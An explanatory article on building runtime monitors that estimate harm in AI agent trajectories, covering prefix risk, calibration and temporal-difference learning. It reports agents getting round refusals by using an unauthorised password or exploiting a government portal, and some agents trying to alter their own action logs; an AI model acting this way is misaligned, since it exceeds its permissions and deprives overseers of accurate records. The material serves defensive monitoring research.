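# Monitoring deployed AI agents for harm at runtime when labelled failures are rare

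## Agents, their trajectories and the task of a monitor

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. It runs commands, opens files or calls web services, reads the results, and chooses its next action. A runtime monitor is a second program that reads the record of these steps while the task is running and estimates whether the run is heading toward harm. Interest in such monitors has grown as agents have moved from looking up information to making changes. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or make financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

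A good monitor is hard to build because harmful runs are rare. A monitor that learns from past failures may have only twenty examples, or even two, among thousands of runs in which nothing went wrong.

### What the monitor reads

The full ordered record of an agent's actions and observations on one task is its trajectory, or run. Here is an invented one, from an agent that looks after servers:

```
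1  read_ticket  4417                   -> "Free disk space on the staging server"
2  run          disk_usage             -> database volume 97% full
3  run          delete_old_snapshots   -> error: permission denied
4  read_file    /opt/backup/config     -> contains password for backup_admin
5  run          delete_old_snapshots --user backup_admin

-> 212 snapshots deleted (31 production)
```

A prefix is the part of a trajectory seen so far. After line 3, the prefix contains an ordinary request and a refusal. After line 4, the agent has an administrator's password that nobody gave it. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and many runs with this prefix would end well, because the agent might report the password or never use it. In this run, the deletion follows on line 5.

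Someone who reviews the run the next morning has all five lines and knows how it ended. The monitor has to give its estimate at line 3 or line 4, before the run ends, and only an estimate made by then can save the 31 production snapshots. The Indian Express draws the same distinction, describing monitoring as watching what an agent does while it acts rather than only checking the final result. But a reviewer can spend an afternoon on one run and call the server's owner, and reviewers supply most of the verdicts from which a monitor can learn.

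Both depend on the record being true and complete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Indian Express, about a fifth of those agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions. A monitor should therefore read a log that the agent cannot write to. About 700 agents worked together in the incident, and Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told the newspaper that none of them looked suspicious individually. A monitor that reads one trajectory at a time cannot detect this kind of danger, however good its estimates are.

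### Harm and task failure

Harm is an outcome the operator wants prevented, such as deleted data or unauthorised access. Task failure means that the agent does not complete its task, whether or not it causes harm. A monitor that treats task failure as harm will flag harmless failures and miss harm caused by agents that complete their tasks.

The run above freed disk space on the staging server, as the ticket asked, but lost 31 production snapshots. If the agent had instead stopped after line 3 and reported that it lacked permission, it would have failed the task without causing any loss. A monitor trained on records of which tasks got done would rate the first run as the better one. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, similarly says that testers should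 look at the methods agents use as well as whether they achieve the task.

The two runs have the same first three lines and diverge at the refusal, where the agent can either fail harmlessly or look for a way around it.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

An OpenAI agent faced the same choice on the live internet in June 2026. OpenAI was running an experimental model on research questions that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. The company did not intend to release the model and had not given it the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes the company's account at length, reports that the question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

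Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for figures on the national health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said that blocks on the site were clearly telling the agent "no". OpenAI said only that the agent had difficulty obtaining the information. The agent then found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, with no account or password. It ran commands, read source code, retrieved internal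 files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the company conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had acted without authorisation.

Most of these steps look unremarkable by themselves. The agent had been assigned to look up health spending, and refused requests are common on the web. Commands running on somebody else's server are alarming, but by the time they appear in the log, the breach has already happened. Any earlier warning lay in the sequence, in which the agent met a refusal at one agency and more at the next but kept trying. Kommersant's *OpenAI извинилась за взлом сайтов правительства Австралии* (2026) notes more generally that single steps can look normal while the problem appears only in the whole sequence. Arora told The Indian Express that a refusal followed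 by a fresh attempt along another route should have counted as a warning sign.

A fixed rule that flags every detour would raise constant false alarms, because agents often run into dead links and closed pages, and trying another source is usually the right thing to do. OpenAI's agents also collected figures from the Institute of Health and Welfare through third-party download services. This looks like a detour too, but IT-Online reports that the material appears to have been public. An operator needs a graded estimate of how dangerous a particular detour has become.

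Nobody stopped the Medicare run. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. That may well be right, but the company is assessing its own monitoring with hindsight. A later incident provides somewhat better evidence. *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, in The News International, reports that after OpenAI had added real-time monitoring and other precautions, it alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This warning came much faster than the one about Medicare, but the hack still took place.

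One can reasonably argue that operators should restrict what agents can reach instead of monitoring them. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and serves web pages from a cache. If those restrictions had been in place in June, the agent could hardly have reached the portal, even without a monitor. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter, but reply that someone has to predict a failure to set limits against it, and that monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted. Restriction is also limited in practice, because an agent that maintains production servers needs access to them.

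### Ten thousand runs with known odds

The probabilities behind real incidents are unknown, so consider an invented agent whose probabilities are fixed. It does ten types of maintenance task, such as freeing disk space or renewing certificates, and its operator has logged 1,000 runs of each type, 10,000 in all. In 2% of runs, the agent obtains a credential that nobody gave it, and 10% of those runs end with production data deleted. If the counts match their expected values, the agent obtains such a credential in 200 runs, and 20 of these end in deletion, which is 1 in 500 of all runs.

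Only deletion counts as harm here. If the operator also counted the agent merely holding the credential as harm, there would be 200 harmful runs instead of 20, and training a monitor would be much easier.

The average task type has 20 runs with the credential and 2 with a deletion. At a rate of 1 in 500, the chance that 1,000 runs of a given type contain no deletion is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 13.5%. Among ten equally dangerous task types, the operator should expect one or two to show no deletions. The operator can reduce this problem by looking for the credential, because it turns up before the deletion in every harmful run, whatever the task. A run's prefix risk is the probability that it ends in harm if the same agent carries on from the present prefix. This risk is 0.2% at the start and 10% when the credential turns up.

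### Labels and the measures of detection

A label is a recorded judgment that a run, or one step of it, was harmful or safe. Labels for whole runs would mark 20 of the 10,000 as harmful and 9,980 as safe. They are easy to obtain in this example because somebody soon notices missing production data. Labelling single steps requires locating the trouble within the run. In the log above, line 5 should plainly be labelled harmful. Line 4 is arguable, because reading a configuration file is normal for a maintenance agent. The Medicare case has a public label for the whole run. The listing *services australia* in the AI Incident Database describes the run as having reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas, without identifying the request at which it went wrong.

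With labels in hand, an operator can grade a monitor. Take the crudest one possible, which raises an alarm whenever the agent holds the extra credential:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Safe runs | 180 | 9,800 | 9,980 |

The monitor's recall, the share of harmful runs on which it raises an alarm, is 20 out of 20, or 100%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of safe runs on which it raises an alarm, is 180 out of 9,980, or 1.8%. Its precision, the share of alarms raised on harmful runs, is 20 out of 200, or 10%.

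Because harm is rare, even a false-alarm rate of 1.8% means that nine alarms in ten lead someone to check a run that would have ended safely. If deletions were ten times rarer and the recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 1%. Plain accuracy is misleading here, since a monitor that never raises an alarm is correct on about 99.8% of these runs.

Most monitors give each step or prefix a danger score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful runs but also flags more safe ones. Two common measures summarise a monitor's performance across all thresholds. They are usually computed from one score per run, such as the highest score among its prefixes.

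- **AUC** is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful run scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one, with ties counting half. The credential alarm, read as a score of 1 or 0, has an AUC of 0.991, where guessing would give 0.5.
- **AUPRC** is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall. For the same alarm it is 0.10, where guessing would give about 0.002, the share of runs that are harmful.

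The same monitor can therefore look almost perfect on one metric and rather poor on AUPRC. When harms are this rare, AUPRC is closer to what the people answering the alarms will experience. But AUPRC depends on the share of harmful runs in the test set, so values from test sets with different shares are not comparable. With only 20 harmful runs, each one that the monitor catches or misses shifts recall by five percentage points.

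These figures also don't account for when the alarm is raised. An alarm raised only at the deletion, on line 5 of the log, would have 100% recall and precision but would come too late to save any data.

Twenty labelled harms is a lot compared with what some real searches have found. OpenAI found the Medicare run by going back over what it called "billions" of evaluation and training runs, and The Indian Express reports that its wider review involves 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. According to The News International, Anthropic told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. That is a narrow category of harm, so the result is weak evidence of how rare harm is in general. People who examine the same run also don't always agree. Srikumar and Nguyen note that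 a reviewer often has to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgment call, which takes knowledge of the field as well as skill in sorting alerts. Accounts of what happened can also change. OpenAI first told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agents' contact with three other Australian sites as "entirely normal", but OpenAI reports that at one of them, the Victorian Department of Health, its agents queried a system with an exposed access key. OpenAI says it is unclear to what extent that information should have been accessible.

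## What a danger score measures

The person on call can learn little from a danger score of 0.1 without knowing what it estimates. It might be the chance that the agent's next command does damage, the chance that the run ends badly later, a distance from normal behaviour, or an expected loss on some scale. These quantities can rank the same runs differently, so a threshold that works for one won't necessarily work for another.

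### The next step and the rest of the run

The hazard of the present step is the probability that the action the agent has just proposed causes harm as soon as it runs. With *h* for the prefix and *a* for the proposed action:

$$\text{hazard}(h, a) = P(\text{harm on this step} \mid h, a)$$

In the maintenance agent's log, reading the backup configuration on line 4 has a hazard of 0 because reading a file deletes nothing. The delete command on line 5 has a hazard close to 1. A monitor that scores hazard can block that command if it checks the command before the server runs it, but it gives no warning at line 4.

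Prefix risk covers the rest of the run. With *Y* equal to 1 if the run ends in harm and 0 if it does not, it can be written as

$$V(h) = P(Y = 1 \mid h)$$

In the running example, the danger score rises from 0.002 to 0.1 when the credential turns up, and to 1 at the deletion. In the 98% of runs that finish without the credential, it falls to 0. The average over all runs stays at 0.002 whether or not the credential turns up in a particular run (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.002). Temporal-difference learning relies on this link between earlier and later estimates.

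The two scores differ when ordinary steps add up to harm. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. The hazard stays near 0 until the agent creates the link, while the prefix risk can rise as soon as the agent moves the file. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports the same pattern from internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company responded with a monitor that reads the whole trajectory.

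Small hazards also add up over several steps. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) used 285 agent runs to estimate how often agents move between five risk levels, from safe to violated. An agent at the "mild" level had a 13% chance of a violation on its next step. If that chance stayed the same for five steps, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%.

Not every score with the name "prefix risk" is a probability of harm. Lin and colleagues train theirs toward a target that shrinks with distance from the harm. The target is 1 on the hazardous step itself. At *k* steps before it, the target is

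$$e^{-(k-1)/\rho}$$

where ρ sets how fast the target decays, and beyond a fixed number of steps it is 0. Suppose ρ is 4 and the deletion always comes five steps after the credential. The target at the credential is then 0.37 in the harmful runs and 0 in the others, so a perfectly trained score would be about 0.04 there, although the chance of deletion is 10%. The score mixes how likely the harm is with how soon it will come. That may well suit a monitor that has to decide when to step in, but nobody should read it as a probability.

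Lin and colleagues give their monitor a hazard score as well, and their tests suggest that the two scores reduce different kinds of error. On a benchmark of data leaks, credential abuse and similar dangers, removing the hazard score cut recall from 77% to 38%. Removing the prefix score instead raised recall slightly, to 83%, but increased the false-alarm rate from 10% to 25%.

### Unusual behaviour

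An operator with no labelled harms at all can still measure how far a run departs from the ordinary. The usual formula is

$$\text{unusualness}(h) = -\log p_{\text{normal}}(h)$$

where *p*<sub>normal</sub> is the probability of the prefix under a model fitted to ordinary runs. Rare prefixes get high scores, whatever makes them rare. The maintenance agent picks up a stray credential in 2% of runs, which gives that event a score of 3.9 with natural logarithms. If 2% of its tickets came in Icelandic, the Icelandic tickets would also score 3.9. The credential multiplies the risk of deletion by fifty, and the language of the ticket presumably does nothing.

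An agent's uncertainty about its next action has a similar weakness. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that learns from people who open and close the gripper at random while it is empty. The robot's uncertainty about what to do with the empty gripper is then very high, although the choice doesn't affect whether the robot succeeds.

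Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, built a monitor of this kind for language-model agents and trained it on 5,752 good trajectories. One recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and updates a running summary, compresses each trajectory into 128 numbers. A second network tries to rebuild the steps from that summary. Training minimises the sum

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

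The contrastive term pulls the summary of a trajectory toward the task it belongs to and pushes it away from other tasks, so it detects a sensible plan for the wrong task. The reconstruction term is large when steps follow each other in ways the network has not learned. On a balanced validation set, the full model had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the contrastive term alone and 0.75 for the reconstruction term alone.

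To test the monitor, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good trajectories. The monitor's F1 scores on two such test sets were 0.88 and 0.94. It took 32 milliseconds per trajectory on a graphics processor, while the language models he compared it with took at least 557. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more, because the summary stays the same size however long the trajectory is.

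These results are good for detecting odd steps, but it is much less clear how far they carry over to detecting harm. In one published example, the altered agent closes a music app and opens some podcasts while looking up new releases, which is out of place but harmless. Advani also tested the monitor on 3,802 trajectories from a security benchmark and 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems, where its recall was 0.86 and 0.92 respectively. Neither collection contains normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have had a recall of 1. In addition, the 184 logs record task failures, which need not involve harm. The GPT-5 test sets did include normal runs, and the reported precision and recall imply false alarms on about 5% of them. At that rate, the maintenance agent's operator would get about 500 false alarms in 10,000 runs, with at most 20 deletions to find.

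### Expected cost

Prefix risk counts every harm as 1. If an agent can cause several kinds of harm, and harm *k* costs *c*<sub>k</sub>, the expected cost from a prefix is

$$C(h) = \sum_k P(\text{harm } k \mid h)\, c_k$$

With a single harm, this is just probability times severity. Suppose that losing the production data costs 10,000 dollars. The expected cost is then 20 dollars at the start of a run, 1,000 once the agent holds the credential and 10,000 at the deletion. The order of the three prefixes is the same as under prefix risk, and it can change only when harms differ in size. The cases below are invented, with costs in dollars:

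| Situation | Hazard of the step | Share of ordinary runs like it | Prefix risk | Cost of the harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the administrator's password | 0 | 2% | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent gets a ticket in Icelandic | 0 | 2% | 0.002 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Agent moves an internal file to a folder it often publishes | 0 | 30% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Agent clears a cache that a colleague still needs | 1 | 30% | 1 | 5 | 5 |

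An anomaly detector would flag the Icelandic ticket but not the file. A hazard score reacts only to the cache. Prefix risk also ranks the cache highest, but expected cost ranks it lowest.

Expected cost is what an operator ultimately cares about, but it is the hardest to estimate because someone has to assign a cost to each harm in advance. Judging severity is difficult even afterwards. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents with its new monitor running, OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its server. An expected cost calculated when the model issued the command would have had to include the possibility that it worked.

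### Why the best prediction is a probability

Learning a prefix risk takes nothing more than runs with known outcomes and a rule that penalises wrong guesses. Take all the runs that share a prefix, and let *p* be the share that end in harm. A monitor gives each of them the score *q*. With probability *p* the outcome is 1 and the squared error is (1 − *q*)², and otherwise the squared error is *q*². The expected squared error is therefore

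$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the error is smallest when *q* equals *p*. At the credential, where *p* is 0.1, the expected error is 0.09 for a score of 0.1, 0.1 for a score of 0, and 0.25 for a score of 0.5. The same argument holds at every prefix, so the conditional probability of harm is the predictor with the least squared error overall.

A value function gives the expected future reward or penalty from each state. If the only penalty is 1 for harm, with no discount, the expected penalty is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*, so the value function is also the best squared-error predictor. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove this for any total reward and use it to predict whether robots will succeed at their tasks. Operators can therefore train monitors with the methods for learning value functions that reinforcement learning researchers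 have refined for decades. The score is also specific to one agent, so the correct values change when the operator updates the agent.

Calibration by itself is a weaker property than this. A score is calibrated if, among all prefixes that get a score of 0.1, 10% lead to harm. A monitor that gives every run 0.002 passes that test perfectly and is useless. The value function is calibrated, but a calibrated score is the value function only if it also uses everything in the prefix that bears on the outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues separate the two properties by splitting the average squared error, known as the Brier score, into two parts:

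$$E[(q - Y)^2] = E[(q - \eta)^2] + E[\eta(1 - \eta)]$$

Here η is the actual frequency of harm among runs that score *q*. The first part is the calibration error. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the score is known, and it shrinks as the score better separates harmful runs from safe ones.

For the maintenance agent, the constant score of 0.002 has no calibration error and a remaining uncertainty of 0.002 × 0.998, or 0.001996. A score that is 0.1 for runs with the credential and 0 for the rest also has no calibration error, and its remaining uncertainty is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.0018. The Brier score improves by only about 10%, even though the second score narrows the search for harmful runs from 10,000 runs to 200. When harm is this rare, an operator who compares monitors by Brier score alone could easily miss the difference.

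### Harm and the agent's own value function

Agents trained by reinforcement learning often already have a value function, but it predicts success at the task, so researchers who wanted safer agents trained a second one, called a safety critic, on failures alone. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) used a critic that estimates the chance of future failure, so that the agent could keep what it had learned about danger when its task changed. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) also used a separate critic, but made it overestimate the chance of failure on purpose, which is reasonable for an agent still exploring but makes the estimates less well calibrated. *SCPO* (2023) writes the chance of a safe run as the expected value of a product with one factor per step. Each factor is 1 if the step is safe and 0 if it is not, so a single unsafe step makes the whole product 0.

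The agent's task values may still contain clues about harm. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that uses only an agent's Q-values, which are the total rewards the agent expects after each available action. The monitor rounds the Q-values, groups situations with the same rounded values, and records which groups the run has visited. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, is trained on labelled runs to estimate the probability of a safety violation from that record. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around that probability reaches 50%.

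Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on 1,000 runs in each of three simulated environments:

| Environment | Violations caught | False alarms | Average share of steps left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 71% |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 77% |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 45% |

Cart-pole is the most informative of the three environments. The agent earns a point for every step the pole stays up, and the run ends if the pole tips over or the cart strays too far from the centre. Only straying counts as a violation, but the agent loses the same future points either way, so expected reward alone can't distinguish the two endings. The forest must have learned from the labels which patterns of Q-values come before straying. In the other two environments the agent receives a penalty for the violation itself, so its Q-values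 already contain some information about harm.

A maintenance agent would be harder to monitor this way. After the refusal on line 3 of the log, the password makes the agent more likely to free the disk space, so its task value rises along with the danger. A monitor that treats low task values as a warning would therefore rate the run as safer when it is more dangerous. A forest trained on labelled runs could learn the reversed pattern, but only if the Q-values differ between dangerous and safe routes to success. Violations were also far more common in these tests than in the running example, occurring in 6% to 13% of runs, yet more than half the alarms in the highway test were false.

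### Agents that never stop

The runs so far have all ended. Suppose instead that the maintenance agent goes from task to task forever, with the same 1-in-500 chance of a deletion each time, and gives up any stray credential when a task is over. Its chance of completing *n* tasks without a deletion is 0.998 to the power of *n*, which drops below one half at the 347th task and tends to 0. The probability that the agent ever causes harm is therefore 1 from every prefix, with or without the credential, so a score that estimates this probability is useless for comparing them. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of earlier methods for robots. Unless a system can be made almost certainly safe forever, its chance of staying safe indefinitely is typically zero from every state, which makes states difficult to compare.

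One remedy is a time limit. Another is a discount, which *MESA* (2021) applies in its safety critic. Harm in the current task counts in full, harm in the next task counts γ times as much, harm in the one after that γ² times, and so on, with γ a little below 1. The result equals the probability of harm for an agent that somebody switches off at random, with probability 1 − γ after each task. For the endless maintenance agent, the choice matters a great deal:

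| Score | Without the credential | With the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the current task | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| Harm within 1,000 tasks | 0.865 | 0.878 |
| Discounted harm, γ = 0.99 per task | 0.167 | 0.249 |
| Harm at any time | 1 | 1 |

A fifty-fold difference in risk almost disappears when the limit is 1,000 tasks. The discounted score preserves more of the difference, but it depends on the discount factor γ, which designers often choose to make training converge. Jang and colleagues argue that such artificial discounts can undermine the guarantees a safety critic is supposed to provide.

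They propose to measure how fast safety decays. Over a long enough period, the chance of still being safe after *n* steps from a prefix *h* is approximately

$$Z(n, h) \approx c\,\varphi(h)\,\lambda^n$$

where *c* is a constant. The decay rate λ describes the agent as a whole and is the same from every starting point, while φ(*h*) describes how safe one prefix is relative to others. (In the language of linear algebra, they are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the operator that carries safety probabilities one step forward.) The endless maintenance agent fits the formula exactly if one counts in tasks. Without the credential, its chance of surviving *n* tasks is 0.998ⁿ. With the credential it is 0.9 × 0.998ⁿ⁻¹, because the current task is riskier and the later ones are not. So λ is 0.998, and holding the credential multiplies the chance of survival by 0.9/0.998, or about 0.90,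 however far ahead one looks.

Jang and colleagues learned such a score for a robot arm that pours almonds into a pan. In one run they show, the score dropped when the gripper had only a precarious hold on the bowl, before any almonds spilled. But the method needs failures to learn from, and the training data contained 203 of them alongside 150 successes. The theory also assumes that the system can get from any safe state to any other before it fails, which isn't true of a software agent that can never give up a credential. The score also treats all failures alike, though Jang and colleagues plan a version that accounts for severity.

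For an agent that handles one ticket and stops, the end of the run is a natural time limit, and 0.002 and 0.1 are the right prefix risks. An agent with an ongoing assignment has no such limit, so its operator has to choose one, such as the next 24 hours. Scores from monitors that use different time limits are not comparable.

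## How temporal-difference learning carries a penalty back to earlier steps

The prefix risks in the running example are known only because the odds were fixed in advance. An operator with real logs knows how each run ended but not the risk at each earlier step. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates those risks by training each step's estimate toward the next step's, and the last step's toward the outcome. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday.

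### The Bellman equation for risk

After a prefix *h*, one more step turns the record into one of several longer prefixes *h′*. The risk at *h* is the average of the risks at those longer prefixes, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$V(h) = \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h)\, V(h')$$

A run counts as over once harm occurs. *V* is 1 if the run ends in harm and 0 if it ends safely. Before the end, the Bellman equation for prefix risk sets *V* to the average of its possible values at the next step, weighted by their probabilities. For the maintenance agent, this rule averages the risks of 0.1 with the credential and 0 without it to 0.002 at the start.

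The probability *P*(*h′* | *h*) combines the agent's choice of action with the server's response, so the equation describes what this agent tends to do. (The safety Bellman equation, which matters for interventions, uses the best available action instead of the agent's usual mixture.) Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form for a state *s*, where *r* is the reward on the next step and γ is the discount factor, applied here at every step:

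$$v(s) = E[\,r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s\,]$$

With a penalty of 1 for harm, nothing for any other step and γ equal to 1, this reduces to the equation for risk.

### The TD(0) update

An operator can't solve the Bellman equation directly without knowing the probabilities in it. But every logged step is a sample from them. The usual way to track an average from samples is to move the current estimate a fraction α of the way toward each new sample. Applied to the Bellman equation, this gives the simplest TD method, TD(0):

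$$V(h_t) \leftarrow V(h_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the TD error, which is the next estimate minus the current one. At the last step, the outcome *Y* replaces the next estimate. Monte Carlo learning uses *Y* in place of the next estimate at every step.

Suppose a monitor of the maintenance agent keeps two values, one for the start of a run and one for when the agent holds the credential. Both begin at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The agent takes the credential in three runs in a row, deleting data in the first two and finishing safely in the third.

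| After run | Outcome | TD(0): start | TD(0): credential | Monte Carlo: start | Monte Carlo: credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deletion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Deletion | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Safe | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

In the first run, the start and the credential both have a value of 0, so TD(0) leaves the start unchanged. It then moves the credential's value halfway to the outcome of 1. In the second run, the start's value moves halfway to the credential's 0.5, and the credential's value rises to 0.75. In the third run, the start's value rises to 0.5 even though nothing was deleted, because TD(0) moves it toward the credential's 0.75 before the safe ending halves the credential's value. Monte Carlo learning lowers both values together.

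All these estimates are far above the true values of 0.002 and 0.1 because the three hand-picked runs, which include two deletions, are not typical, and a learning rate of 0.5 gives the latest run half the weight. Sutton and Barto report that the estimates keep fluctuating with recent outcomes if the learning rate is constant. If the rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, TD(0) with a separate value for each state converges to the correct values with probability 1.

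### Where the risk rose

Once the values are right, the TD errors show at which step each run became more or less dangerous:

| Run | Error at the first step | Error at the end | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential, then deletion | +0.098 | +0.900 | +0.998 |
| Credential, then safe finish | +0.098 | −0.100 | −0.002 |
| No credential, safe finish | −0.002 | 0 | −0.002 |

The errors in each row add up to the outcome minus the starting estimate of 0.002, because every intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once. This sum is the Monte Carlo error at the start, and TD learning divides it among the steps where the forecast changed. Someone reviewing a harmful run could skip the obvious jump at the deletion and look for the earlier rise of 0.098, when the agent read the password. A rise shows where the forecast changed, but the cause could be something the server returned rather than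 a mistake by the agent.

When the values are correct, the errors average zero at every kind of step. At the start, the error is +0.098 in 2% of runs and −0.002 in the other 98%. Once the agent holds a credential, the error is +0.9 in 10% of runs and −0.1 in the other 90%. An operator can therefore check the monitor by averaging the errors over new runs. If the average is clearly above zero whenever the agent holds a credential, either the monitor's estimate of the danger there is too low or the agent has changed since training.

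Passing this check in the middle of a run proves little by itself. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, the earliest known use of a TD method, trained its evaluation of each position toward its evaluation of the next, but never toward the result of the game. A program that gave every position the same score would have matched the next evaluation perfectly. Samuel found that his program sometimes got worse during long stretches of self-play. Sutton suggests that it may have drifted into evaluations that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning. A monitor's final score for a run therefore has to be trained toward the run's actual outcome, so the operator has to know how at least some runs turned out.

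### Long runs

In the example above, the starting state's estimated value was still 0 after the first deletion because TD(0) moves a penalty back only one step per pass through a run. This delay is a much more serious problem in a run of sixty steps than in a run of two. If the operator has 20 harmful runs of 60 steps each and trains on each one once, the penalty moves at most 20 steps back from the deletion, even if all the runs go through the same states.

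An *n*-step target shortens the journey. The monitor trains each estimate toward the one *n* steps later, or toward the outcome if the run ends sooner:

$$V(h_t) \leftarrow V(h_t) + \alpha\,[\,V(h_{t+n}) - V(h_t)\,]$$

With *n* equal to 1 this is TD(0), and with *n* at least as long as the run it is Monte Carlo learning.

The operator can also replay a stored run backwards, updating the last step first, so that each earlier step moves toward a value that already reflects the harm. In the example, this would put the credential at 0.5 and the start at 0.25 after the first run. Reverse replay can't begin until the run is over, but Sutton recommends it for learning from an existing database, which is how most monitors would learn from logs.

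The differences are large. Suppose a 60-step run always ends in deletion, each step has its own value, all values begin at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first step's value then takes this many passes to reach 0.5:

| Method | Passes |
|---|---|
| TD(0), forwards | 119 |
| TD(0), backwards | 60 |
| 10-step targets, forwards | 11 |
| Monte Carlo | 1 |

Reverse replay carries the penalty to the first step on the first pass, but the penalty halves at every step on the way, so this helps less than one might expect. With a learning rate of 0.9, reverse replay would take 7 passes and forward replay 66, but each estimate would depend heavily on the latest outcome.

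TD(λ) avoids having to pick one value of *n*. Every TD error corrects all the earlier steps of the run, and the correction shrinks by a factor λ for each step back. (This λ has nothing to do with the decay rate in EigenSafe.) With one value per state, an error at step *t* changes the estimate at an earlier step *k* by

$$\alpha\,\lambda^{\,t-k}\,\delta_t$$

On the first run of the example, a λ of 0.5 gives the credential 0.5 and the start 0.25. With λ at 0.9, a step ten places before the last one gets 35% of the final correction. Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0). Sutton shows that with λ at 1, the corrections over a whole run add up to those of Monte Carlo learning, provided the monitor applies them only at the end. The method needs very little memory because the monitor can keep a running total of which steps deserve credit, multiply it by λ at each step and add the newest one.

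Sutton tested several values of λ on predicting whether a random walk with five inner positions would leave on the right, using 100 training sets of ten walks each. After one pass through the data, a λ of about 0.3 gave the smallest error. TD(0) did worse, which Sutton attributes partly to its slow propagation. When he presented the same walks repeatedly until the estimates settled, TD(0) did best. For an operator who can replay the logs, slow propagation therefore mostly means more computing time, though the increase can be considerable with long runs.

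### What a discount does to distant harm

The discount factor γ is easy to confuse with λ because both reduce a penalty's effect on more distant steps. However, λ changes how fast the estimates are learned, while γ changes what they estimate. In a pole-balancing example with a penalty of 1 for dropping the pole, Sutton and Barto value a failure *K* steps away at −γ<sup>*K*</sup>. With γ at 0.95, a harm that is certain to happen in 100 steps has a danger score of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. That is only three times the score of an ordinary maintenance run that has just begun, and far below the 0.1 of a run that holds the credential and will probably end well.

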